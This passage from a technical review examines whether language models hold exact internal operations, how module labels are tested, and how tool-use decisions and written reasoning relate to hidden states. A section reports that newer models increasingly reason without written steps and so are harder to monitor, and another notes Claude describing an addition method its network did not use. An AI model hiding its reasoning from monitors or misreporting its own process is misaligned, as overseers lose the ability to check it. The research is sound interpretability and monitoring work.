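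Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program and the model made identical predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The models were trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens, and the method failed for every model that could not also handle inputs of up to 150. It worked for all eight algorithmic tasks whose models could handle the longer inputs, and for 9 of 14 formal languages (such as correctly nested brackets) whose models could. Transformers that have learned a general method therefore often contain a short program, while the others seem to rely on more tangled computations. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but suggest that it might contain small ones for particular tasks.

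Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did try language models. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of which tokens an attention head attends to and had it write a Python function that predicts this from the text alone. The score for each function is the overlap between real and predicted attention:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â).

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%.

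Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 3B with programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%, or about 0.15 in next-token loss. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not fall much until they had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads.

However, many of these heads do very little. A common type attends mainly to the first token, whatever the text. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads harmed text prediction no more than replacing them with programs did. In GPT-2, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results on the multiple-choice questions until about half the heads had been deleted or replaced. The programs have a clearer advantage over deletion for the heads replaced later, but they match those heads less closely.

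Even a program that matched perfectly would explain only which tokens an attention head attends to. The original weights still determine what information the head takes from those tokens and how that information changes the hidden state. The programs are also not very specific to their heads, since the best match for 96% of GPT-2's heads was a program written for a different head.

### Exact operations or close approximations?

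An exact adder gives the right sum for every pair of numbers within its limits, so other operations can rely on its output. None of these experiments found an operation in a language model that meets this standard. A single step in *Latent Assembly* was 86% to 94% accurate, far less than a calculator, although some of the errors may come from the maps the researchers fitted rather than from the model's own computation.

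The models contain something more organised than a list of memorised answers. The same component works in different contexts, and changing its input usually changes the output as a symbolic account predicts. But these results come from tests with small numbers, short tables and fixed formats, where an approximation can look exact. In Videla's tests, Llama's subtraction broke down as the answers got longer, which would not happen with a general procedure that ran without errors.

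The strongest evidence for real discrete algorithms comes from the small transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled, because those models kept working on inputs up to three times as long as any they had trained on. For language models, the evidence supports approximate computation with a partly symbolic organisation. An engineer could reasonably label part of a language model "ADD" as a hypothesis about what it does, but could not rely on that part the way a programmer relies on an addition instruction.

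## Are internal operations easier to read and combine than external calls?

Tzamos and Shaska both argue that moving an operation into the network makes a system easier to understand. Tzamos calls tool use "opaque" because the model hands over control and gets back an answer without the steps that produced it. Percepta's interpreter is "transparent" because it writes its steps as tokens. Shaska argues that if the operations are linear block maps, an engineer can find out what a chain of them does by multiplying their tables, without running the model.

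Defenders of external tools can reply that each call leaves a log, which for a calculator contains the tool's name, arguments and result. The model has no access to the calculator's internal steps, but an engineer can read its code and rerun it on the same arguments. The complaint that external tools are opaque therefore applies more to the model than to a human observer.

This reply works for calculators but not for every tool. Toolformer's translator was itself a neural network, a company may keep its search engine's code secret, and a database can return a different answer to the same query tomorrow.

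### What an observer can see

The table below compares an external call with three internal arrangements. A silent module, such as Dhanraj and Eliasmith's Python function, computes without writing text. The comparison applies when the engineer has the model's weights and can record its hidden states.

| What the observer wants to see | External call | Compiled interpreter with a written trace | Silent module | Learned mechanism |
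|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | In the log | In the program | In the module's design | Inferred from experiments |
| Arguments | In the log | In the program or trace | Recordable at the module's input | Estimated with probes |
| Steps | In the log, if the tool writes them there | Mostly in the trace | Recordable inside the module | Partly inferred from experiments |
| Result | In the log | In the trace | Recordable at the module's output | Estimated with probes |
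| Reason for choosing it | Not shown | Not shown | Partly shown, if someone wrote the trigger | Not shown |
| Use made of the result | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

An external call does well on the first four rows, and anyone can read its log without special equipment. A silent module can match it only if an engineer records the module's input and output values and knows how to decode them.

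A silent module can make it clearer why an operation was chosen. In Rivadeneira Quintero's addition module, the trigger is a written condition about where the word "Reply" appears, so an engineer can tell exactly what turned the module on. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's module compares a score with a fixed threshold, so an engineer can tell only that the encoder classified a question as multiplication, not what in the question led to that classification.

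None of the arrangements shows what the model does with a result, but an engineer can test this by changing the result. With an external calculator, the engineer replaces the returned 8 with a 9 in the text and checks whether the model's answer changes. With a silent module, the engineer has to make the same change in a vector of thousands of numbers without altering anything else.

### The trace, not the location

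Percepta's interpreter is easy to follow because it writes a trace, but a program outside the network can write one too. For 3 + 5, a conventional WebAssembly interpreter could print 3, then 5, then 8 as it executes the same four instructions. The traces from @austegard.com's rebuilt version matched a conventional interpreter's exactly, so no one could tell from the traces alone which came from the transformer.

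Percepta's trace does have one advantage over a printout. The network has no other memory of earlier steps, so it has to read its operands from the trace. If an engineer changed the 5 to a 6 before the addition, the network would output 9. An external program stores its values separately from the printout, so a mistake in the printing code could produce a false record of a correct calculation.

Even so, Tzamos exaggerates in claiming that every intermediate step appears in the trace. The network computes the depth of the stack and its place in the program without writing them down, though an observer can reconstruct both. The trace's length is a bigger practical problem. The hard Sudoku puzzle took about 5.4 million tokens, and a person reading one token per second would need two months to finish. An engineer would have to search such a trace with software, much as they would search the log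 of any other program.

Operations inside a network can also run without writing out a trace, as LM2's compiled layers do. Tzamos mentions a further step, compiling programs directly into the weights. This might be faster, but it would remove the text that makes Percepta's current design readable.

### Calls that never happened

A log of tool calls doesn't show when a model should have made a call but didn't. To find these cases, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions, ten times each, without tools. If a model got a question wrong even once, they counted that model as needing a tool for that question. They then offered the models a calculator or a search tool and recorded which questions led to a call.

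The models' decisions to call a tool disagreed with this measure of need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Llama 3.2 3B had the worst result. According to the paper's counts, it called the calculator for 25% of the arithmetic problems it needed help with and 31% of those it could solve alone. It failed to call the calculator for 1,559 problems it needed help with, and a call log would not show these failures.

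The hidden states contained better information than the models' behaviour suggested. Before a model had written anything, a linear probe could often predict which arithmetic problems the model would need help with, though the probes were weaker on factual questions. In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues also used the probe to force a call when it predicted a need for one and block the call otherwise.

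The table shows how often the decision was wrong by their measure. The figures for never calling a tool are calculated from their counts for all questions, while the others come from questions the probe was not trained on.

| Model and questions | Model decides | Never call | Follow the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
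| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often, so most of its improvement on arithmetic could have come from removing the calculator. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is more impressive, because neither always calling nor never calling would have come close to the probe's accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues describe a gap between knowing and doing, and attribute most wrong decisions to models failing to act on what they know. "Knowing" is a strong word for a probe's output. The researchers trained the probe on the correct labels, and they note that an arithmetic problem's difficulty is often visible in its form, so the probe may partly be detecting long expressions. The hidden state contains information that would help the model decide, but this doesn't show that the model represents its own limits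 as such.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar signal in six models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights. The tasks included calculations, factual lookups and procedures with many steps. The probes had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. But the models tended to use tools whenever they had them. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

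Asking a model to explain its decision did not reliably help. When Sun and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model wrote that it intended to call a tool but then failed to produce a valid call, so anyone relying on its written reasoning would have expected calls that never happened.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* gives a reason to be careful with the probe results. In its experiments, adding vectors to the hidden states of five open models could make tool calls more or less frequent. But the hidden states at the steps where the models called tools did not align with those vectors as consistently as they would if a single direction represented "call a tool", and different kinds of tool had largely different internal patterns. A probe that works for calculators may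 therefore not work for web searches.

An internal module can make the same mistakes about when to act, but its gate has a value at every token, even when closed, so an engineer can record when it nearly opened. With access to the weights, an engineer can similarly record the probability of the token that starts an external call, as Cheng and colleagues did.

### When does the model work out the answer?

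Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could show how they use tools and results. But a model might settle on an answer while reading the question and write plausible steps afterwards. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested for this with small puzzles in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, meaning written reasoning.) In one puzzle, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. Three worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out its steps, which for this puzzle are B = 5 and then A = 1 + 5 = 6.

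The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer and token position to read the values of A and B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the written steps identified A 17.9% of the time and B 50.5%. During the written steps, accuracy rose to at least 97% for both. The values usually became readable a few tokens before they appeared in the text. Eight other models showed the same general pattern.

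To check whether the model uses these values, Kudo and colleagues also copied hidden states from a run on a different puzzle. Copying them at the written steps could switch the final answer to the other puzzle's, while copying them at the question had little effect. The answer depended mostly on the latest step that contained the necessary information. For example, the 6 depended heavily on the line A = 1 + 5 just before it.

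This is good evidence that the final answer depended on the written steps in these puzzles. But all the values were single digits, and the models had to follow a fixed format. Some calculation also began before the models wrote anything. In Qwen2.5-32B, a probe could read B correctly 67.4% of the time at that point.

Written steps also don't show how the network gets from one step to the next. "B = 2 + 3, B = 5" shows the operands and the result but not how the network added them. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described a method the network had not used. When Llama 3.2 3B made a mistake in one of the puzzles, the probe often found the correct value at an earlier step, but the model wrote only the wrong one.

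Newer models can do much more without writing out their steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release and describes its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

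Researchers at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps improves as they get better at predicting text during initial training. Some architectural changes also increase this ability, according to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). Developers want better text prediction for many other reasons, so the amount of unwritten reasoning will probably keep growing. A silent module would move more of the calculation out of the text, but its designers would at least know what it was supposed to compute.

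### Checkpoints inside the calculation

Symbolic components could make some of this hidden work visible without making the whole network readable. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) proposes that a model pass its intermediate results through checkpoints. People must be able to understand what a checkpoint means without a separate interpretability tool, and changing its value must change the later calculation predictably.

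Yang's main example is a system that handles refund requests, with a checkpoint for the refund amount. If a customer returns an $80 item and the shop deducts a $15 fee, the checkpoint should contain 65. If it contains 650, software can stop the process or correct the number before the system pays anyone, even if the neural network that produced the number is unreadable.

Yang accepts that most of the network will remain this way. A network can store far more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap, and it would lose that capacity if every direction had to have one clear meaning. A few readable checkpoints would sacrifice much less of it. The argument for having several is that one alone doesn't show which earlier step went wrong. If the amount is 650, separate checkpoints for the price and the fee could show whether the system misread the price or subtracted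 incorrectly.

The refund itself, though, can be checked outside the network. An external call such as `issue_refund(650)` also contains the amount, and the orchestrator can hold the call until a rule or a person approves it. The model could include the price and the fee as arguments too. An internal checkpoint would add information only if the written arguments differed from the values the model actually used.

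The checkpoint is guaranteed to contain the value the model uses only if the designer closes every other route to the output. This is difficult in a transformer because the residual stream carries information from earlier layers past each layer. In Dhanraj and Eliasmith's system, later layers still receive part of the original hidden state. If a refund system worked the same way, an auditor could change 650 to 65 at the checkpoint and later layers might still recover the 650.

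Yang's paper argues for a direction of research and contains no experiments. It acknowledges that nobody has a set of symbols that covers everything a general language model does, or a general method for connecting such symbols to a neural network. Deciding which knowledge should be symbolic is also hard. Exact rules suit the syntax of a programming language, but whether two words are near-synonyms is a matter of degree. Checkpoints therefore look most practical for narrow tasks with a few important quantities, which are also the tasks where developers can most easily define a good external call.

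### Types that match and meanings that don't

Two operations may not work together even if each can be read separately. With Shaska's linear block maps, an engineer can at least check a long chain once for all valid inputs instead of studying each run.

But the combined table no longer contains the intermediate steps. Modulo 5, adding 2 and then 4 gives the same table as adding 3 and then 3, because both add 1. If the model used the combined table and got a wrong answer, an observer could not tell which original operation was at fault. A log of two external calls would show the value between them. An engineer can keep the internal steps separate and record the value after each, but then loses some of the speed that combining them was meant to provide.

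A type checker can confirm that one operation returns a number and the next accepts one, but not that the number means the same thing in both. Suppose one tool returns the number 5 for a distance in miles, and another takes a distance in kilometres and calculates how long it takes to cycle. At 10 kilometres per hour, the second tool would return 30 minutes instead of about 48, even though both tools work correctly and the types match. Declaring separate types for miles and kilometres would catch this mistake, provided that the tools use the units they declare.

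This problem affects both external and internal operations, but it is easier to find between external tools. An engineer can see the 5 in the log and read in the documentation that one tool uses miles and the other kilometres. Inside a network, the two operations also have to represent the number as a vector in the same way. One module might write the ones digit first while the next reads the tens digit first, turning 24 into 42. Nothing would report an error, because 42 is still a valid number of the right type. *Latent Assembly* needed specially fitted maps to link even operations that the model had already learned.

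Tzamos expects internal abilities to accumulate like software libraries, with each new module connecting to existing ones without retraining the whole system. Modules that work on separate problems can already share a model, but Rivadeneira Quintero's multiplication and object-tracking modules clashed in Gemma, which shows that sharing a hidden state can cause conflicts even when neither module depends on the other's output. Two external programs running in separate processes can't interfere with each other's memory in this way.

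External tools can still affect each other through the model. Each new tool adds a description to the model's input and another option the model can choose wrongly. The models in Sun and colleagues' tests already called tools on easy tasks where they didn't need them. A developer can remove a troublesome tool by deleting its description. A gated module is almost as easy to remove if the model's other weights haven't changed since someone attached it, but after further training the model may depend on it.

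## How can one test that a module does what its label says?

The label "adder" on a module inside a language model combines four claims: the module adds the numbers it receives, those numbers are the ones in the question, the module runs when a question needs a sum, and the rest of the model uses its result. Each claim needs its own test because some can be true while others are false.

| Claim | Test | Evidence against the claim |
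|---|---|---|
| The module computes a sum | Feed it known numbers | It receives 3 and 5 and returns 9 |
| Its inputs carry the numbers in the question | Decode the inputs, or copy them from a run on another question | The question contains 3 + 5 but the module receives 3 and 6 |
| It runs when it should | Try questions that need a sum and questions that don't | It stays off for 3 + 5 or turns on for a date |
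| The rest of the model relies on its result | Replace or remove the result | The engineer changes the 8 to a 9 and the model still answers 8 |

The four diagnostics that Shaska proposed for the typed design bear only on the last two rows.

### What 3,000 correct answers establish

The simplest way to test a function is to try random inputs. If a module is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent trials is

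(1 − p)ⁿ.

A module with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Such a run therefore rules out error rates above roughly 0.1% at the 95% confidence level.

That still allows up to 100,000 wrong answers, which is 0.1% of the 10⁸ pairs of numbers with up to four digits. Lowering the bound to a single pair would take about 300 million random trials, three times as many as testing every pair once. An engineer who can feed numbers directly into a small module should therefore test every pair, as Turkcan did for Loom's 8-bit subtraction. This is impossible for 20-digit numbers, which form about 10⁴⁰ pairs.

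The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. Rivadeneira Quintero's addition modules passed 3,000 random problems despite a known weakness on long runs of carries. Writing problems that would trigger a suspected weakness is often more informative than testing another thousand random ones.

An engineer can test a module that executes programs by running the same programs on a conventional interpreter, as Turkcan did. Comparing every intermediate value shows where the module and the interpreter first differ, and catches mistakes that cancel out before the final answer. This test covers only the programs the engineer tries.

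### What *Sketchpad* certifies

A formal proof starts from a precise description of the module and derives a statement about every input that meets certain conditions, including inputs nobody has tried. Software such as Lean can check each step, but the proof guarantees nothing beyond that statement.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) combines a proof with an exhaustive test on real hardware. It trains Qwen3.5-0.8B, which can read images, to do arithmetic on a picture of a sheet of paper. At each step the model reads three cells and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. An ordinary program, the runtime, writes these outputs on the sheet and moves to the next cells. For 27 + 35, the model first reads 7, 5 and no carry, and outputs 2 with a carry of 1. It then reads 2, 3 and the carry, and outputs 6.

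An addition view has two digit cells, each containing one of ten digits or a blank, and a carry that is either present or absent, so there are 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible views. The other operations bring the total to 2,446. The model receives nothing from earlier steps beyond what is in the view, so it can't treat the nine-hundredth column differently from the second if the two look the same. Mohsenvand proved in Lean that a model that is right on every view the runtime presents is right on problems of any length. The model then passed on all 2,446 views in a check that took three and a half minutes on an Apple M4 laptop.

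The check also measured how much rounding error the model can tolerate. A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and the correct token led its closest competitor by at least 3.02, so errors smaller than 1.51 in each score cannot put a competitor ahead. In normal use the laptop processes up to 32 views together, which changed the scores by at most 1.09 in the combinations tested. This is good evidence, but not proof, that all combinations stay within the limit. Other hardware needs a new check, which by default repeats only the tenth of the views with the smallest leads. Compressing an earlier version of the model to 4 bits changed some leads from +9.4 to −8.9, which would have produced wrong digits.

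The restriction to three cells is essential. Mohsenvand also proved that if each step can read the earlier ones, as in written reasoning, no finite set of tests is enough. For any such set, the proof constructs a model that passes every test and fails on a longer problem. The model has a correct lookup table and one attention head that pushes it towards a wrong answer. If the longest test has 10 tokens, the push is

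4k / (35 + n)

times the lead of the right answer, where n is the number of tokens so far and k is how many of them are of a certain kind. When all of them are, the push is 0.89 at 10 tokens and 1.02 at 12, so the model starts making mistakes just beyond the tested length. The theorem applies to tests of a model's outputs. Someone who examined the head's weights could calculate where it would fail, so an interpreter with a growing trace, such as Percepta's, could still have a proof based on its weights.

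*Sketchpad*'s certificate covers the model's individual steps but not the runtime, a few hundred lines of ordinary code that lay out each problem and control the main loop of a division. It also doesn't cover the translation of a question into a calculation. A version trained for conversation wrote the right calculation for 92.8% of word problems, so for the other 7% or so, the certified arithmetic would have been applied to the wrong calculation.

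The decision to use the sheet is uncertified too, but Mohsenvand tested it on new phrasings. When the conversational version used the sheet, it was right to do so 99.4% of the time (its precision), and it used the sheet for 98.9% of the problems that needed it (its recall). Precision would probably be lower in everyday conversation, where fewer messages call for exact arithmetic.

On 220 sums and products with up to 1,000 digits, *Sketchpad* made no mistakes and GPT-6.1 Sol made three. GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong answers looked just like its right ones, and nothing guarantees that its next answer will be correct.

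### Replacing a value inside the network

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether part of a network holds the quantity in its label, which input-output tests cannot show. This method compares the network with a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) represents an algorithm as a graph in which each value is computed from earlier ones, so researchers can change a value and work out the consequences. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if making matching changes to both always leads to the same output.

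The standard test is the interchange intervention, which Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, traces to work by Geiger and colleagues from 2021 onwards. Suppose a model calculates 2 + 3 + 4, and an engineer has labelled one part of its hidden state "sum of the first two numbers". The proposed algorithm is

P = a + b, answer = P + c.

The test has four steps.

1. Run the model on 2 + 3 + 4, where P should be 5 and the answer 9.
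2. Run it on 5 + 1 + 7, where P should be 6, and record the labelled part.
3. Run 2 + 3 + 4 again, but replace the labelled part with the recording.
4. Check whether the answer is now 6 + 4 = 10.

A different answer can suggest what the labelled part really contains.

| Answer after the swap | Likely content of the labelled part |
|---|---|
| 10 | The sum of the first two numbers |
| 9 | Nothing that affects the answer |
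| 13 | The final answer |
| 7 | The second number |
| 12 | The first number or the third |

The last row is ambiguous because 5 + 3 + 4 and 2 + 3 + 7 are both 12. Copying from 6 + 0 + 9 instead would distinguish the two cases, since the answer would be 13 for the first number and 14 for the third.

One success could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of problems. Feucht and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For cases where no single coordinate holds the value, they also describe a training procedure that leaves the network unchanged and searches the hidden state for a few directions whose replacement gives the predicted answers. The engineer should then test those directions on new pairs, because they were selected for their success on the old ones. Even this may not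 be enough, because a swap can work through a spurious pathway, the subject of *Parasite Features* (2026).

High accuracy is evidence that the labelled part carries the partial sum and that later layers use it. It does not show how earlier layers got 5 from 2 and 3. A related test in *Sketchpad* shows why location needs separate evidence. Mohsenvand shifted the model's hidden state from the average for one output towards the average for another. Making this shift after layer 20 produced the intended output in 79 of 80 addition steps, but making it after any layer up to 15 never did. The certificate alone would not have ruled out the claim that the digit was already settled at layer 10.

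Ablation is a simpler intervention: the engineer removes a module's output or replaces it with an average value. If the model needs an adder, ablating it should lower the model's accuracy on sums but leave its answers about history unchanged. But removing a component that only delivers the numbers to the adder would cause the same failures. Ablation therefore tests whether the model depends on a component, but not what the component computes. The interchange test is more specific because the engineer predicts a particular new answer.

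### Can a model read a label from the weights?

These tests all start from a proposed label. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that a language model could supply one by reading a network's weights as text, without running the network. GPT-6 Astra named the game each of four small networks played and the shape each of three image generators drew.

Critics quickly pointed out how much the setup revealed about the networks. Each input to the game networks was a grid cell with a stated role, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to plot the strength of the first-layer weights. In the Breakout plot, the agent appears as a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves.

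*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) finds that only three of the experiments used raw weights alone, and none of those involved a language model. For the edit that stopped Qwen's reasoning loops, Astra wrote Python programs and ran the model on practice problems. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this edit amounts to activation steering, an existing technique that pushes hidden states in a chosen direction.

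Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. In a result Maier considers stronger, Astra identified every attention head that copies earlier text in three small language models, with no false positives, though it used a method that human researchers had already published.

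Replications confirmed that models get real information from weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. On three new games the researchers had designed, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action did. Astra could often pick out a deliberately poisoned language model, but it never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour.

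A few successes can give a misleading impression of a model's accuracy. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model, correctly named all three games it had finished analysing. But Goworek and colleagues found that it was right in only 38% of 132 attempts.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and new networks that read the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, so their weights had no picture-like layout. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts but never recognised Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong and Breakout, it found which bytes mattered, then named them from remembered maps of the console's memory.

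Claude did better on structure than on meaning. In all 15 runs on small language models, its answer included the main copying head. It gave English as the training language every time, although ten of those runs used models trained on Python code or romanised Japanese. When Kundu disguised simple control tasks with extra inputs and actions, Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, usually because the network's shape matched that benchmark.

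A model can find a real group of outputs and give it a false label, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) showed in a single run. The image dataset CIFAR-10 has four classes of vehicle and six of animal, in a standard order. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing what the network computed. Claude still found that these four outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the standard order, so it called the aeroplane output "bird". Every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong.

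Reading the weights worked best on networks that a language model had written. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to Astra and Claude in separate sessions and asked each to translate it into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to both models, two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, so a label such as "aims at the remaining bricks" would be false even though the network scores over 500 points. Astra had set only about 4% of the weights, much as in a compiled program, whereas a trained network uses nearly all of them.

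### Networks written with explanations

An AI agent that writes a network's weights itself can explain each change as it makes it. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude write small transformers this way and forbade training. On 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication, all 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 produced networks that scored 100% on 2,000 new examples.

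The network for greatest common divisors repeats one step 1,000 times, replacing a pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). From 12 and 18, it produces (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), which gives 6. The explanation, a version of Euclid's algorithm, is correct, and 1,000 steps are just enough for the three-digit numbers in the test. But 1,000 steps would only reduce 5,000 and 1 to 4,000 and 1. Mehta and colleagues warn that a perfect score does not guarantee correct answers on other inputs.

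The explanations were tested in two ways. A separate language model audited the edits for changes that a person could not understand. Claude then described each finished network in at most 200 words, and a new session tried to rebuild the network from the description and the task. The rebuilt networks scored 100% on all 13 tasks, but this is weak evidence that the descriptions helped, because the original agent had also succeeded without one. The size of the networks is better evidence that the descriptions conveyed the design. Networks rebuilt from a description had on average 1.74 times as many weights as the originals, while those rebuilt without one had about 2,000 times as many.

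In another experiment, a readable model made it possible to spot a misleading result. The agent was writing features of stories to predict listeners' brain activity, and its score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104. The new features encoded position in the story, not the meaning of the words. They captured a pattern that appears at the start and end of every brain scan, so "responds to language" would have been the wrong label for much of the model's success.

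Rebuilding a network tests its description as a whole, but not whether each part does its stated job. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the agent's explanations staying faithful to its edits. An engineer could test one part of their sentiment classifier more directly. According to the classifier's explanation, one attention layer detects a word such as "not" and reverses any positive evidence after it. If the engineer disabled that reversal, the classifier should start to label "not good" as positive, but its label for "good" should not change.

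## Why can a module pass such tests and still be mislabelled?

A test checks whether a module behaves as its label predicts. Two labels can predict the same behaviour, and then even passing many tests doesn't show which label is right.

### Right answers in the wrong code

Suppose a module does addition modulo 5, where 3 + 4 = 2, and an engineer expects it to store each number a as itself. But training has led the encoder to store 2a, also modulo 5, and the decoder to convert the result back.

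| | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the question | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Inside the module | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The encoder doubles each input modulo 5, so 3 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 3. The module adds these to get 4. The decoder multiplies by 3, which undoes the doubling, and returns 12, or 2 modulo 5.

This works for all 25 pairs of numbers. An interchange intervention also succeeds, because it copies the code from one run to another without anyone reading it. But an engineer who reads the codes as ordinary numbers will misread every one except 0.

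Addition permits 20 codes of this kind, and the engineer expects only one of them. The encoder can store ka + c for any k from 1 to 4 and any c from 0 to 4, if the decoder subtracts 2c and then divides by k.

In the typed design, Shaska treats two graded transformers as equivalent if a change of basis within each grade turns one into the other. Doubling the digits modulo 5 is such a change, because it only reorders the coordinates of their one-hot vectors. The relabelled model makes the same predictions and has the same loss, so training does not favour the intended code.

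The identifiability lemma applies only once someone has fixed the coordinates, so it does not prevent mislabelling. In the doubled code, the table A₂ turns 2a into 2a + 2, which is the code for a + 1. An engineer could check all 25 entries of the table and still wrongly label the block "add 2", when it adds 1 to the number in the question.

Researchers who study neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, call this problem a reasoning shortcut. The system gives correct answers, but its internal symbols do not mean what their names suggest. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained networks to name two handwritten digits using only their sum as a label. In one experiment, the training data contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each made of two even or two odd digits. A network could read 4 as 9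 and 8 as 3 and still get 12 for 4 + 8. Networks trained with a method called Semantic Loss scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

Complete data does not always prevent such shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues also trained networks on all eight combinations of three bits to determine whether the bits contained an odd number of 1s. They kept only networks that had learned the task almost perfectly, and all of these had learned a shortcut. The shortcuts disappeared when the architecture kept the bits separate.

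A mislabelled symbol can be harmless until someone reuses it. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that correctly stops for both red lights and pedestrians, even though it classifies pedestrians as red lights. If engineers reuse its symbols in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into a pedestrian.

Fixing a few of the codes in advance removes much of the ambiguity. For addition modulo 5, fixing the codes for 0 and 1 rules out the other 19 labellings. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, describe a system with three symbols, where each must be one more than the last modulo 3. The rules allow three labellings, and fixing one symbol leaves only the intended labelling. They also provide software that searches for alternative labellings. However, they prove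 that deciding whether any exist is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of rules.

A second task that uses the same codes can also expose an incorrect code. If the module multiplied 3 by 4 in the doubled code, it would calculate 1 × 3 = 3, and the same decoder would return 4 instead of 2. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on a few pairs of digits. With Semantic Loss, the score for recognising the digits rose from 0.0 when the networks were trained on sums alone to 99.8 when they were trained on both sums and products.

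Labelling the symbols directly is the most dependable remedy, but it is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) still lists cheap and effective alternatives as an open problem. For arithmetic, software can generate the labels cheaply. Dhanraj and Eliasmith gave each digit a fixed vector and trained their encoder on labelled digits, which protects their system well against relabelling.

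### Extra messages in a labelled channel

A value can have the right meaning and still carry other information. Researchers know this problem best from concept bottleneck models, image classifiers that first identify properties a person can understand and then predict the answer from those properties alone. For example, a model might predict a bird's species from its wing colour and beak shape. A person can read the properties and correct any that are wrong.

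Leakage occurs when a channel contains information that does not belong to its label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the final answer as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true value of a property, Ĉ is the model's representation of it and Y is the answer. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage therefore means that the channel reveals more about the answer than the property itself could.

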